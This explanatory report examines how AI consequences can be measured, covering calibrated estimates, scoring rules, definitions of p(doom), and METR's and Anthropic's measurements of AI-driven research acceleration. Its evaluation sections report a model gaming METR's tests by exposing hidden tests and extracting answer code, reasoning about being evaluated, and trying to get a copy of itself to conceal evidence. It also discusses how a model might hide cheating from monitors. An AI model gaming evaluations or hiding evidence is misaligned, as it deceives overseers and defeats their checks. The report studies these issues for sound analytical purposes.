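# Measuring the speculative consequences of AI: calibrated estimates, decomposition and their limits

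## What it means to measure something uncertain

Some of the consequences that people hope for or fear from artificial intelligence, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI systems, have never occurred. Companies, governments and funders still have to decide now how much to spend on preventing such disasters, and many of their advisers put numbers on the danger. Those numbers can come from a hunch or from methods that statisticians, psychologists and business analysts developed for other things that are hard to observe. These methods include ranges with a stated confidence, models that split a question into parts, and rules for choosing what to find out next.

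In a typical dispute, one person puts the probability that AI causes human extinction this century at 10%. Another replies that no such number can mean anything, because the event has never happened, nobody can rerun the century a thousand times and count, and the 10% only expresses a feeling. Whether or not they disagree about AI, they disagree about what a measurement is. A committee of British scientists debated that question for most of the 1930s without reaching agreement.

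### Hubbard's definition and its repair

Douglas Hubbard's *How to Measure Anything*, a book for managers first published in 2007, defines measurement as "a quantitatively expressed reduction of uncertainty based on one or more observations". By this definition, a measurement can still have a large error. Hubbard is suspicious of exact figures, because a number without a margin of error often means that nobody took a sample or ran an experiment. His definition builds on the work of the engineer Claude Shannon, who in 1948 defined information as the uncertainty that a signal removes for a receiver who already knew something.

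Luke Muehlhauser introduced the book to the AI debate in August 2013 with his *Review of Douglas Hubbard's How to Measure Anything*. He was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, and the review appeared on LessWrong, a forum whose readers were already arguing about those risks.

The book's boldest claim is that "intangibles", such as public image or employee morale, are all measurable. Hubbard argues that if a thing matters, it must make some detectable difference, or nobody would have a reason to care about it. If people can detect it, they can detect more or less of it, and if they can detect it in some amount, they can measure it. In *Measuring everything that matters* (2024), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, the host offered love as a hard case. Hubbard asked whether people had ever seen one couple more in love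 than another and, if so, what they saw.

Hubbard also thinks that people give up on measurement because they don't know how much they can learn from a little data. His favourite demonstration is the "Rule of Five". Suppose you ask five randomly chosen employees how long they commute, and they answer 30, 60, 45, 80 and 60 minutes. The chance that all five lie above the median of the whole firm is 1/32, the same as five heads in a row, and the chance that all five lie below it is the same. So there is a 93.75% chance (1 − 2/32) that the median lies between 30 and 80 minutes. This method needs a population to sample, and there is none for human extinction. Hubbard does include rare events in his list of measurable things, such as the failure of a rocket that has never flown, but there he claims only that observation and reason can inform the estimate.

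His definition also has a flaw, which a reader pointed out in the comments under Muehlhauser's review. A single observation can increase uncertainty. Suppose someone is 90% confident that a coin has landed heads, and then receives evidence that is nine times as likely if it landed tails. The evidence changes the odds for heads from 9:1 to 1:1, so their confidence drops to 50%, the greatest uncertainty possible with two outcomes. Under a literal reading of the definition, this isn't a measurement, even though they have learned something.

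The solution is to consider the observation before knowing its result. Suppose the evidence comes from a witness who names the correct side nine times out of ten, whichever side it is. Entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty, is 0 bits for a certainty, 1 bit for an even chance and 0.47 bits for a 90% belief.

| The witness names | Chance of this report | Belief in heads afterwards | Uncertainty left |
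|---|---|---|---|
| heads | 82% | 98.8% | 0.10 bits |
| tails | 18% | 50% | 1 bit |

The weighted average of the last column is about 0.26 bits, well below the 0.47 she started with. This holds in general. Expected uncertainty after an observation is never higher than before it, and it stays the same only when the evidence has no bearing on the question. Hence the repaired definition: a measurement is an observation that one can expect to reduce uncertainty about a quantity, even if it does not remove it. (Another commenter thought that Hubbard knew all this and had only wanted to avoid a clunky sentence.)

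The correction matters for AI because surprising evidence about unlikely events usually increases uncertainty. If an analyst gives a 2% probability to some loss of control, then raises it to 20% after a safety test goes badly, the entropy of her estimate rises from 0.14 to 0.72 bits. The test was still a measurement, provided that its result depended on whether the danger was real. Without that dependence, she would learn nothing about the danger, even from a very precise score.

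### The vocabulary and the five steps

A few terms recur throughout this report, and Muehlhauser relays business examples for most of them. A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person expects an event. For example, marketing experts might give an advertising campaign a 0.4 chance of failing. A 90% interval is a range that the estimator thinks is 90% likely to contain the true value. Security experts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs gave an interval of 25,000 to 65,000 for the number of people an agency-wide virus attack would affect. Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. If the campaign earns $40 million when it works and loses $5 million when it fails, its expected value is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 5, or $22 million.

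Uncertainty can come from chance variation in the world or from a lack of knowledge, which is called epistemic uncertainty. A commenter on the review illustrates the difference with a biased coin from one of two equally likely batches. Coins from one batch land heads 60% of the time and coins from the other 80%, so the overall probability of heads is 70%. Finding out which batch the coin came from removes the epistemic uncertainty, but the toss remains a matter of chance. Much of the uncertainty behind a 10% estimate for extinction is epistemic, because people do not know how hard advanced AI systems will be to control or how governments will react to early trouble. Evidence can therefore reduce it. Whether a single percentage can adequately represent this lack of knowledge is a separate dispute.

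Hubbard calls his whole procedure Applied Information Economics. In Muehlhauser's summary it has five steps:

1. Define the decision, and the variables that would make it easier if you knew them better.
2. State what you know about each variable now, as a range or a probability.
3. Pick a variable and compute what further information about it would be worth, and go straight to step 5 if no variable repays the cost of measuring it.
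4. Measure the variable with the high information value, then return to step 3.
5. Decide, and act.

Hubbard begins with the decision, where most people would begin with the quantity. He concedes to Clearer Thinking that a measurement has no value if it could not inform any behaviour. By that standard, settling the dispute over extinction has no value to a funder's decision if the funder would spend the same money at a 1% risk as at 30%.

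The 10% belongs at step 2, which records what somebody thinks before the measuring starts. Hubbard counts such an estimate as a measurement in its own right, but of the person's uncertainty. Training can make people better at stating that uncertainty, but it does not make their estimate an observation of AI.

### Whether a number makes a measurement

A British committee first met in 1932 to decide whether human sensation could be measured. Its 19 members argued over a scale of loudness and were still divided in their final report of 1940. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), one of the scale's inventors, tried to settle the dispute by defining measurement very broadly as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules". He thought the interesting question was which rules were used, because the rules determine what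 one may do with the numbers.

Stevens distinguished four scales. A nominal scale, such as the numbers on football shirts, only tells things apart. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness scale for minerals, ranks them without fixing how much harder one is than the next. An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so 20° is not twice as hot as 10°. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Ranks are enough to calculate a median, but a mean requires equal intervals. If an organisation has its staff rate AI risks from 1 to 5 and reports an average of 3.4, it has assumed that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Stevens admitted that psychologists routinely averaged ordinal data, often with fruitful results.

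Hubbard uses Stevens to include yes-or-no questions in his own definition of measurement. The outcome of a company's patent dispute, for example, falls into one of two classes and is not a quantity. The number describes the uncertainty about the outcome, as in "an 85% chance that we win".

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell objects to this sort of generosity. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, defends the older view, from the physical sciences, that to measure something is to find its ratio to a unit of the same kind. If a is a length and b is the metre, measuring a means finding the number r such that a = r × b. This works only if the attribute has the right internal structure. Any two lengths must either be equal or differ by some third length. Adding lengths must give the same total in any order or grouping, and the series of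 lengths must have no gaps. One can partly check this by hand with rigid rods, since a rod that exactly spans y followed by z should also span z followed by y. Physicists also have evidence, though indirect, that temperature and density have this structure.

The claim that an attribute has this structure is therefore a hypothesis that can be false. Michell concludes that a quantitative science must first test whether the attribute is quantitative, and only then build instruments to measure it. He calls skipping the test "at best speculation and, at worst, a pretence at science". Of the 44 books defining measurement that he found in the psychology library of a large European university, 39 followed Stevens's pattern and none came close to the traditional definition. He continued this criticism in *Is psychometrics pathological science* (2008) and *Representational measurement theory* (2020).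 In the first, he complains that under Stevens's definition a procedure counts as measurement whether or not a quantitative attribute is involved.

Michell's argument challenges the middle step of Hubbard's chain of reasoning. If people can see more or less of something, they can rank it, but that does not prove it comes in amounts. For example, one couple may be visibly more in love than another without there being any fact about how many times more.

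Hubbard can answer that he never needed love to be a quantity, since his numbers describe uncertainty. But then we have to ask whether degrees of belief are quantitative. The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in *Truth and probability* (written in 1926, published in 1931) that they can be measured by the odds at which a person accepts bets, and he gave axioms for rational choice that imply the laws of probability. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* describes the essay as a sketch of how to measure degrees of belief empirically. In a simplified version, someone who will pay at most 10 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if an event occurs believes in the event to degree 0.1. This scale has a unit and a true zero, so 10% is twice 5%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Stevens himself later put probabilities on what he named an "absolute"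 scale, meaning that they can't be rescaled without losing information.

Whether a particular person's beliefs fit that scale is still an empirical matter. Suppose she would pay 12 cents for a ticket on extinction by 2060 but only 10 cents for one on extinction by 2100. The 2100 ticket wins whenever the 2060 ticket does, so her numbers are not probabilities. Nobody would be left to collect on a bet on extinction, so evidence that she means what she says has to come mostly from her answers to other questions.

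The three views treat a 10% probability of catastrophe differently. For Hubbard, it is an acceptable starting point, and measurement consists of the observations that revise it. On Stevens's approach, its status depends on the rule used to assign it. If the speaker follows something like Ramsey's rule, it is a probability. If she only means that she is more worried than a colleague who said 5%, it is a rank, and multiplying it by eight billion lives produces a meaningless number. Michell writes about abilities, attitudes and sensations, and does not discuss forecasts. Applied to them, his objection would be that nobody should treat the 10% as a measurement until someone has shown that expectations about such events have quantitative structure.

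The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds little consensus among philosophers on how to define measurement, and treats the view of it as information-gathering as one of several strands, most of them compatible. Hubbard therefore overstates his case when he tells Clearer Thinking that science has used the word in his sense for about a century. The sceptic in the opening dispute also claims too much, because a betting rule gives the 10% a definite meaning as a statement about the speaker. How much anyone can learn from it about AI depends on the observations she based it on, which cannot be inferred from the figure alone.

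### Four kinds of target

The answer to a question about the consequences of AI can be a probability, a date, a magnitude or the value of an action. The business examples below come from Muehlhauser's review.

| Target | Form of the answer | Business or textbook example | AI question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an event | a number from 0 to 1 | an advertising campaign fails | Will AI cause human extinction before 2100? |
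| Date | a range of years | the year Newton published his law of gravitation | When will AI systems do most AI research unaided? |
| Magnitude | a range in some unit | people whom a virus attack affects | How much damage will an AI-aided cyberattack do? |
| Worth of an action | a difference in expected value | leasing a machine for $400,000 a year | What does delaying a model's release gain or cost? |

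In the textbook example, a 90% interval for the year Newton published makes sense on its own because he did publish. A takeover by AI may never happen, so anyone who gives a range of years for it must first give the probability that it happens at all. Otherwise, the range implies that a takeover is certain. Stevens also distinguishes calendar years, which form an interval scale, from durations, which form a ratio scale. A wait of ten years is therefore twice as long as a wait of five, but the ratio of one calendar year to another has no useful meaning.

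Magnitudes are the easiest to defend against Michell, because deaths, dollars and hours have units and clearly add up. The usual difficulty is defining them, such as deciding which deaths to count, over what period, and compared with what.

The worth of an action is the hardest target to measure because it includes the other three and also needs a common unit for everything at stake. One reader of the review liked Hubbard's method for almost any question except the one that interested them most, which was how bad it is to violate someone's rights. The reader noted that American cost-benefit analyses value a life at somewhere between $1 million and $10 million. Better data on murders would not tell us how much worse it is to be murdered than to die in some other way, and a decision about AI that trades money or progress against lives raises the same kind of question.

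## Turning a vague consequence into something observable

Before anyone can put a range on a consequence of AI, they have to define what they are estimating. Hubbard helps his clients do this by asking what they mean by the thing, why it matters to them, and what they observe when there is more of it.

Hubbard's example in *How to Measure Anything* is the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which was considering seven IT security projects. It wanted to know which deserved the money and, once they were running, whether security had improved enough to justify spending more. Hubbard found that nobody there had worked out what "IT security" meant. When he questioned the staff, they settled on defining better security as a reduction in the number and severity of agency-wide virus attacks, unauthorised access to computer systems, unauthorised physical access, and disasters such as fires and floods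 that hit the department's equipment. They listed these events because each caused losses. For example, virus attacks took up working time, and intrusions exposed the department to legal claims.

After that, the department could count virus attacks per year and estimate the cost of each. The question about why it matters kept the list relevant. Attempted attacks that a firewall blocks are easy to count, but they cost almost nothing, so a rise in their number is little help in deciding whether to buy a better firewall. However, any harm that nobody thought to list, such as a loss of trust among veterans, counts as zero.

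When no observable comes to mind, Hubbard suggests looking for a trail left by whatever is being measured, or creating one. For example, Amazon could track how many of its books were gifts once it offered gift wrapping. A shop chain can try a new returns policy in some stores and compare them with the rest. He also tells people to imagine that the value is surprisingly high and ask what they would then expect to see.

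### What "AI will speed up AI research" could mean

The claim that AI will speed up AI research is vague. It could mean that AI does a larger share of the work, that researchers finish their tasks sooner, or that AI models improve faster from year to year. One of these can happen without another. For example, if researchers spend most of their time waiting for computers to run experiments, AI could write all their code without making the next model arrive much sooner.

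People who worry about the claim mostly fear that AI systems will improve faster than companies can test them or governments can respond, so the pace of improvement is the quantity to watch. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a version of this measure in its safety rules. According to Cotra's (2026) summary of the rules in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress counts as dramatically accelerated if it meets two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the increase must plausibly be due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

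Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, have tried four instruments that bear on the claim.

| Instrument | What someone observes | What they infer | Who does the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | a model's successes and failures on software tasks with known human times | how long a task the model can complete half the time | METR, which also decides what counts as cheating |
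| Developer trial | hours spent on tasks with and without AI | how much working time AI saves | the developers, who record their own hours |
| R&D Automation Index | Slack messages and other work records | the share of research that Claude "leads" | Anthropic's own models |
| Growth in test scores | scores of successive Anthropic models | how much faster the models now improve, and why | METR, using data from Anthropic |

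### The time horizon

To measure a model's time horizon, METR gives it over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR got most of the human times by paying skilled people to do the tasks against the clock. It then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the model's results, relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

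If h is the horizon and t is the human time for a task, the odds of success are (h/t)^β, where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical model with a horizon of four hours and β = 1 completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. A manager who needs an 80% success rate would get a horizon of one hour from the same curve. The hours measure how long tasks take humans. They do not indicate how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

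In June 2026, METR (2026) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model used code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts.

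| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

The usual rule of counting cheating attempts as failures makes sense for someone who wants to know what work they can safely hand over to a model. It is less suitable as a test of ability, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting these attempts as successes partly measures how well the model can fool the grader. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

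METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It instead relied on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Even a robust horizon would measure how well a model does software tasks, not how much it speeds up research. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI accelerates AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

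### Asking people and timing them

It is easy to ask people whether AI speeds them up, but their answers can be inaccurate. In an example from Hubbard, a firm adds up 5,000 time sheets and finds that its sales staff spend 34% of their time with clients. An observer then checks on random staff at random moments and finds them with clients 13 times out of 100, which gives a 90% interval of 7.5% to 18.5%. Hubbard prefers the observer's range to the single figure from the time sheets because nobody knows how far off the time sheets are or in which direction.

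METR did something similar with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer, according to METR's account of the follow-up (METR, 2026). Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

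Later survey answers show the same optimism. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated in retrospect that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, in the middle of the trial. Their estimate for March 2026 was 2, and their forecast for March 2027 was 2.5. Value is not the same as speed, so these figures do not strictly contradict the trial. But METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any subgroup it examined, perhaps because they had the earlier gap between perceived and actual productivity in mind.

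The trial has since become harder to run. METR started a second one in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because more developers refused to take part rather than work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and one admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Some ran AI agents on one task while they worked on another, and struggled to say how long either had taken.

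So the trial was most informative when AI helped these developers little. As the tools improved, the people and tasks that gained most from them dropped out of the sample. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or a return to fixed tasks that developers cannot pick themselves.

### Two measurements from inside Anthropic

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates work by AI's role in it, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February,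 and none at AL5.

The 26% figure depends heavily on where raters draw the line between "collaborates" and "leads". More than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or higher, so at least 64% was one level below "leads". A rater with a slightly looser idea of close direction could move a good part of that 64% into "leads". Anthropic has said it used its own models for the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is a risk and that the field has no standard method.

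The 26% also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. In Stevens's terms the levels are ordinal, so we can report the share of work at each level, but we can't infer how much time is saved by moving from one level to the next. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), but it would go no faster if supervising Claude took as long as doing the work.

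Between August and October 2026, METR investigated the pace of improvement using Anthropic's internal data, including unreleased models' scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result: scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI.

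Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the staff figure very weak evidence, because people answered informal polls with little effort and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already objected to an earlier Anthropic survey because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

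The estimate from test scores is far better, but it also depends on the definition. Anthropic had published a lower figure, 1.7, which left out new models that the company had not released. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 if it included models from other companies. Progress may also have been unusually slow during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. And "twice as fast" compares points gained per year, which is valid only if a point near the top of the index is as big a step as a point lower down. Michell wants that kind of assumption tested before anyone calls the result a measurement.

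Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a factor of two, and most of these ranges include it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Test scores alone cannot settle the question, because the policy also requires that AI be the plausible cause. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

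### What people mean by "doom"

People often cite p(doom), the best-known number in the debate about AI risk, without defining it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes it as a best guess at the probability of an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario, and notes that some people mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Elon Musk has said around 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome". The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has given 10% to 20%, though he calls such estimates a wild guess. These similar figures show agreement only if all three men have the same event in mind.

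Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish catastrophic risks from existential risks, which are often called by the same name. A catastrophic risk affects roughly a tenth of the world's population or more but allows for recovery. An existential risk allows no recovery, either because everyone dies or because humanity permanently loses its power or its prospects. Both categories include harms other than death. Mass unemployment could be catastrophic on this definition, and a permanent dictatorship could be existential even if it killed few people.

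Suppose a forecaster holds the following beliefs about what AI will do this century. The numbers are invented.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 2% |
| Humanity survives without mass death, but permanently loses control of its future | 5% |
| At least a tenth of humanity dies, and the survivors recover | 6% |
| None of these | 87% |

One person's p(doom) is 2% if doom means extinction, 7% if it means existential catastrophe, 8% if it means mass death with or without recovery, and 13% if it means any of these. She could give all four answers without changing her beliefs, because each uses a different definition of doom.

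Hubbard's question about why it matters helps to choose among them. A charity that stores food for the survivors of a disaster needs the 6%, because its stores would be useless in the other two scenarios. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future needs the 7%. Both also have to set a date and decide whether a pandemic counts if a terrorist designed the virus with help from a chatbot. Anyone who averages a panel's estimates has to make the same choices before asking the experts.

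Extinction and a permanent loss of control are both hard to observe. Extinction is well defined, but nobody would be around to record it. People might see a loss of control, but they could never confirm that it was permanent. They can, however, look today for evidence of the abilities AI would need. According to Axios, it would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, concealing what it does, evading human monitors, gaining access to real-world systems and avoiding being switched off. Testers can check for all of these abilities, but estimating the probability of disaster from the results requires a separate argument.

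### Proxies that drift and measures that invite gaming

All of these observables are proxies for something people care about but cannot observe directly. A proxy can stop tracking its target even if nobody cheats. If Veterans Affairs bought better detection software, its count of virus attacks might go up while its security improved. Similarly, the benchmark scores behind METR's estimate come from tasks whose results are easy to check, so they may exaggerate progress on research problems where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

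Rewards make matters worse. If the department paid its IT staff for low attack counts, they would have a reason not to look hard for attacks. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Anthropic has reasons to prefer both higher and lower numbers. It is preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that Claude leads a growing part of its research. But faster progress brings the company closer to a threshold in its own safety rules, which is a reason to prefer lower numbers. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the company's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". That is a good reason to want outside raters, though it does not prove that Anthropic deliberately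 skewed the figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

An AI system can also game the measure used to evaluate it. Grey and Segerie describe specification gaming, in which a system scores well in an unexpected way that follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol did this when it sought out the hidden tests. Hubbard warns of a related effect in people, called observer bias. In one study, workers became more productive whatever the researchers changed about their workplace, apparently because they knew they were being watched. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, so a test of its behaviour may not show how it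 acts elsewhere.

A fall in the rate of detected cheating does not by itself show that a model is more trustworthy, because the rate would fall whether the model had become honest or had learned to hide its cheating. METR could therefore become more worried if a later model shows much less misbehaviour. For now, METR takes some comfort from how easy the misbehaviour is to see, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But the incidents that OpenAI reported include attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

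## Calibrated estimates and how far the skill carries

After defining a consequence of AI, an analyst must then estimate how large or how likely it is, given present knowledge. Hubbard has his clients do this with 90% intervals. He trains them first, because most people make their ranges far too narrow. In some studies, the true value lay inside people's 90% intervals only half the time.

### Testing a range

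Suppose you have to give a 90% interval for the year Isaac Newton published his law of gravitation, and you say 1670 to 1690. In *How to Measure Anything*, Hubbard checks such ranges with an imaginary bet. You can either win $1,000 if the true year falls inside your range, or spin a dial that gives you a 90% chance of winning $1,000. If you would rather spin the dial, you are less than 90% sure of your range and should widen it. If you would rather bet on the range, you can narrow it. When you have no preference, the range is your 90% interval. Research suggests that this method improves people's estimates even when the money is imaginary.

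A range can pass the dial test and still be lopsided. You might think there is a 1% chance that Newton published before 1670 and a 9% chance that he published after 1690. Hubbard therefore has people check each end separately. A 90% interval leaves 5% on either side, so you should be 95% sure that Newton published after your lower year and 95% sure that he published before your upper year. In this case you would move both ends up, perhaps to 1675 and 1700. (The answer is 1687.)

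Hubbard also asks for reasons the estimate might be right and reasons it might be wrong. For example, you may be confusing Newton's book on gravitation with his later book on optics, which would be a reason to doubt the upper end.

The last part of the training is to answer many such questions and check the results. A perfectly calibrated person expects nine of ten 90% intervals to contain the true value. By chance, seven or fewer will contain it about 7% of the time, and five or fewer about once in 600 tests. Ten questions are therefore enough to identify someone whose 90% intervals contain the true value only half the time, but telling 80% from 90% takes many more.

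Hubbard claims that "assessing uncertainty is a general skill that can be taught with a measurable improvement". The word "general" matters most here, because clients practise on trivia, such as questions about Newton, to get better at estimating other things. Trivia make good practice because the answers are available at once.

### Scoring a forecast

A trainer can grade intervals by counting how many contain the true value. A single forecast of 90% on a yes-or-no question can't be marked right or wrong, so graders use a scoring rule. The Brier score is (f − x)², where f is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better under both rules.

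If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, her Brier score is (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01. If it doesn't happen, her score is 0.9², or 0.81. The table also gives her logarithmic scores and the scores for other forecasts.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
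| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

The two rules differ most at the extremes. A forecaster who wrongly claims certainty gets a Brier score of 1, which she can make up for on other questions. Her logarithmic score is infinite, so her average stays infinite however well she does on the rest.

Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose someone believes an event is 70% likely. If she says so, her expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 90%, it rises to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9², or 0.25. Exaggerating worsens her expected score by the square of the gap between what she believes and what she says, here 0.2² = 0.04.

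Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Statisticians therefore split the average Brier score into the uncertainty of the questions themselves, plus the calibration error, minus the "resolution", which measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't. Practice with trivia can reduce the calibration error, but better resolution on a question about AI usually requires knowing something about AI.

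### What training achieves

Much of the early evidence comes from Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, psychologists in Oregon. In *Training for calibration* (1980), they gave people eleven sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback after every session. The participants learned a lot, but almost all of the learning came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had much the same result. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

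Between three months and a year later, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff invited some of these 24 people back for a test of 500 two-choice questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more inhabitants (*How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, 1980). They compared this group with untrained people from a job listing and with eight "experts", who had read the research on overconfidence and included Lichtenstein and Fischhoff.

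| Group | People | Correct answers | Answers given as certain | Correct when certain | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12 | 68% | 22% | 85% | 0.0118 |
| Trained | 15 | 67% | 10% | 96% | 0.0055 |
| Experts | 8 | 75% | 8% | 97% | 0.0100 |

Trained people claimed certainty less than half as often as untrained people, and were wrong much less often when they did. The eight experts overcorrected, and all of them were underconfident. They were right 75% of the time but only 68% confident on average, so their calibration was about as bad as the untrained group's.

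But the trained group's good result may be partly luck. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had sorted the questions by difficulty in advance, for example by how close the two populations were. Across all the groups, people got 81% of the easier half right and 58% of the harder half. Their confidence should have dropped as much as their accuracy, but in the trained group it dropped only 30% as much, compared with 37% in the untrained group and 60% among the experts. Training had shifted people's confidence to the right level for questions about as hard as those they had practised on, and the test happened to be about that hard.

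Someone who has learned calibration on trivia will probably be overconfident again on harder questions, because her confidence will fall less than her accuracy. Most questions about the long-term effects of AI are surely harder than trivia questions that compare two cities. She should make her ranges wider than feels natural, but nobody can tell her how much wider until some of those questions have answers.

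Other researchers have found that feedback helps. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. They found that feedback on people's calibration improved it. In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) found that feedback on performance reduced overconfidence.

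The most realistic test came from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in four forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. Each year, participants could choose from 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The project randomly assigned participants to a training module of less than an hour or to no training. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better. On the tournament's scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2, training would have improved a score of 0.40 to between 0.36 and 0.38.

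That is a good result for an hour's work, and random assignment makes the comparison fair, at least in the first year. Afterwards, people could drop out, and the analysis includes only those who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. But the experiment did not isolate the effect of calibration training, because the module also taught people to look for comparable past cases, average independent estimates and update on new evidence. Chang and colleagues could not tell which lessons had helped.

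### Forecasts for ten years or more

Most of the Good Judgment Project's questions had answers within six months. Luke Muehlhauser looked for old long-range forecasts that he could check against what happened, and concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that it is hard to learn much from them.

Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. One forecast from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced from menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A computer had beaten the world chess champion by then, but it's unclear whether a machine that can only play chess has a high IQ. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. In 1967, someone predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and older by 2000. Researchers later found two sources for the true figure, but the sources disagreed substantially, and one counted only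 people aged 15 and older.

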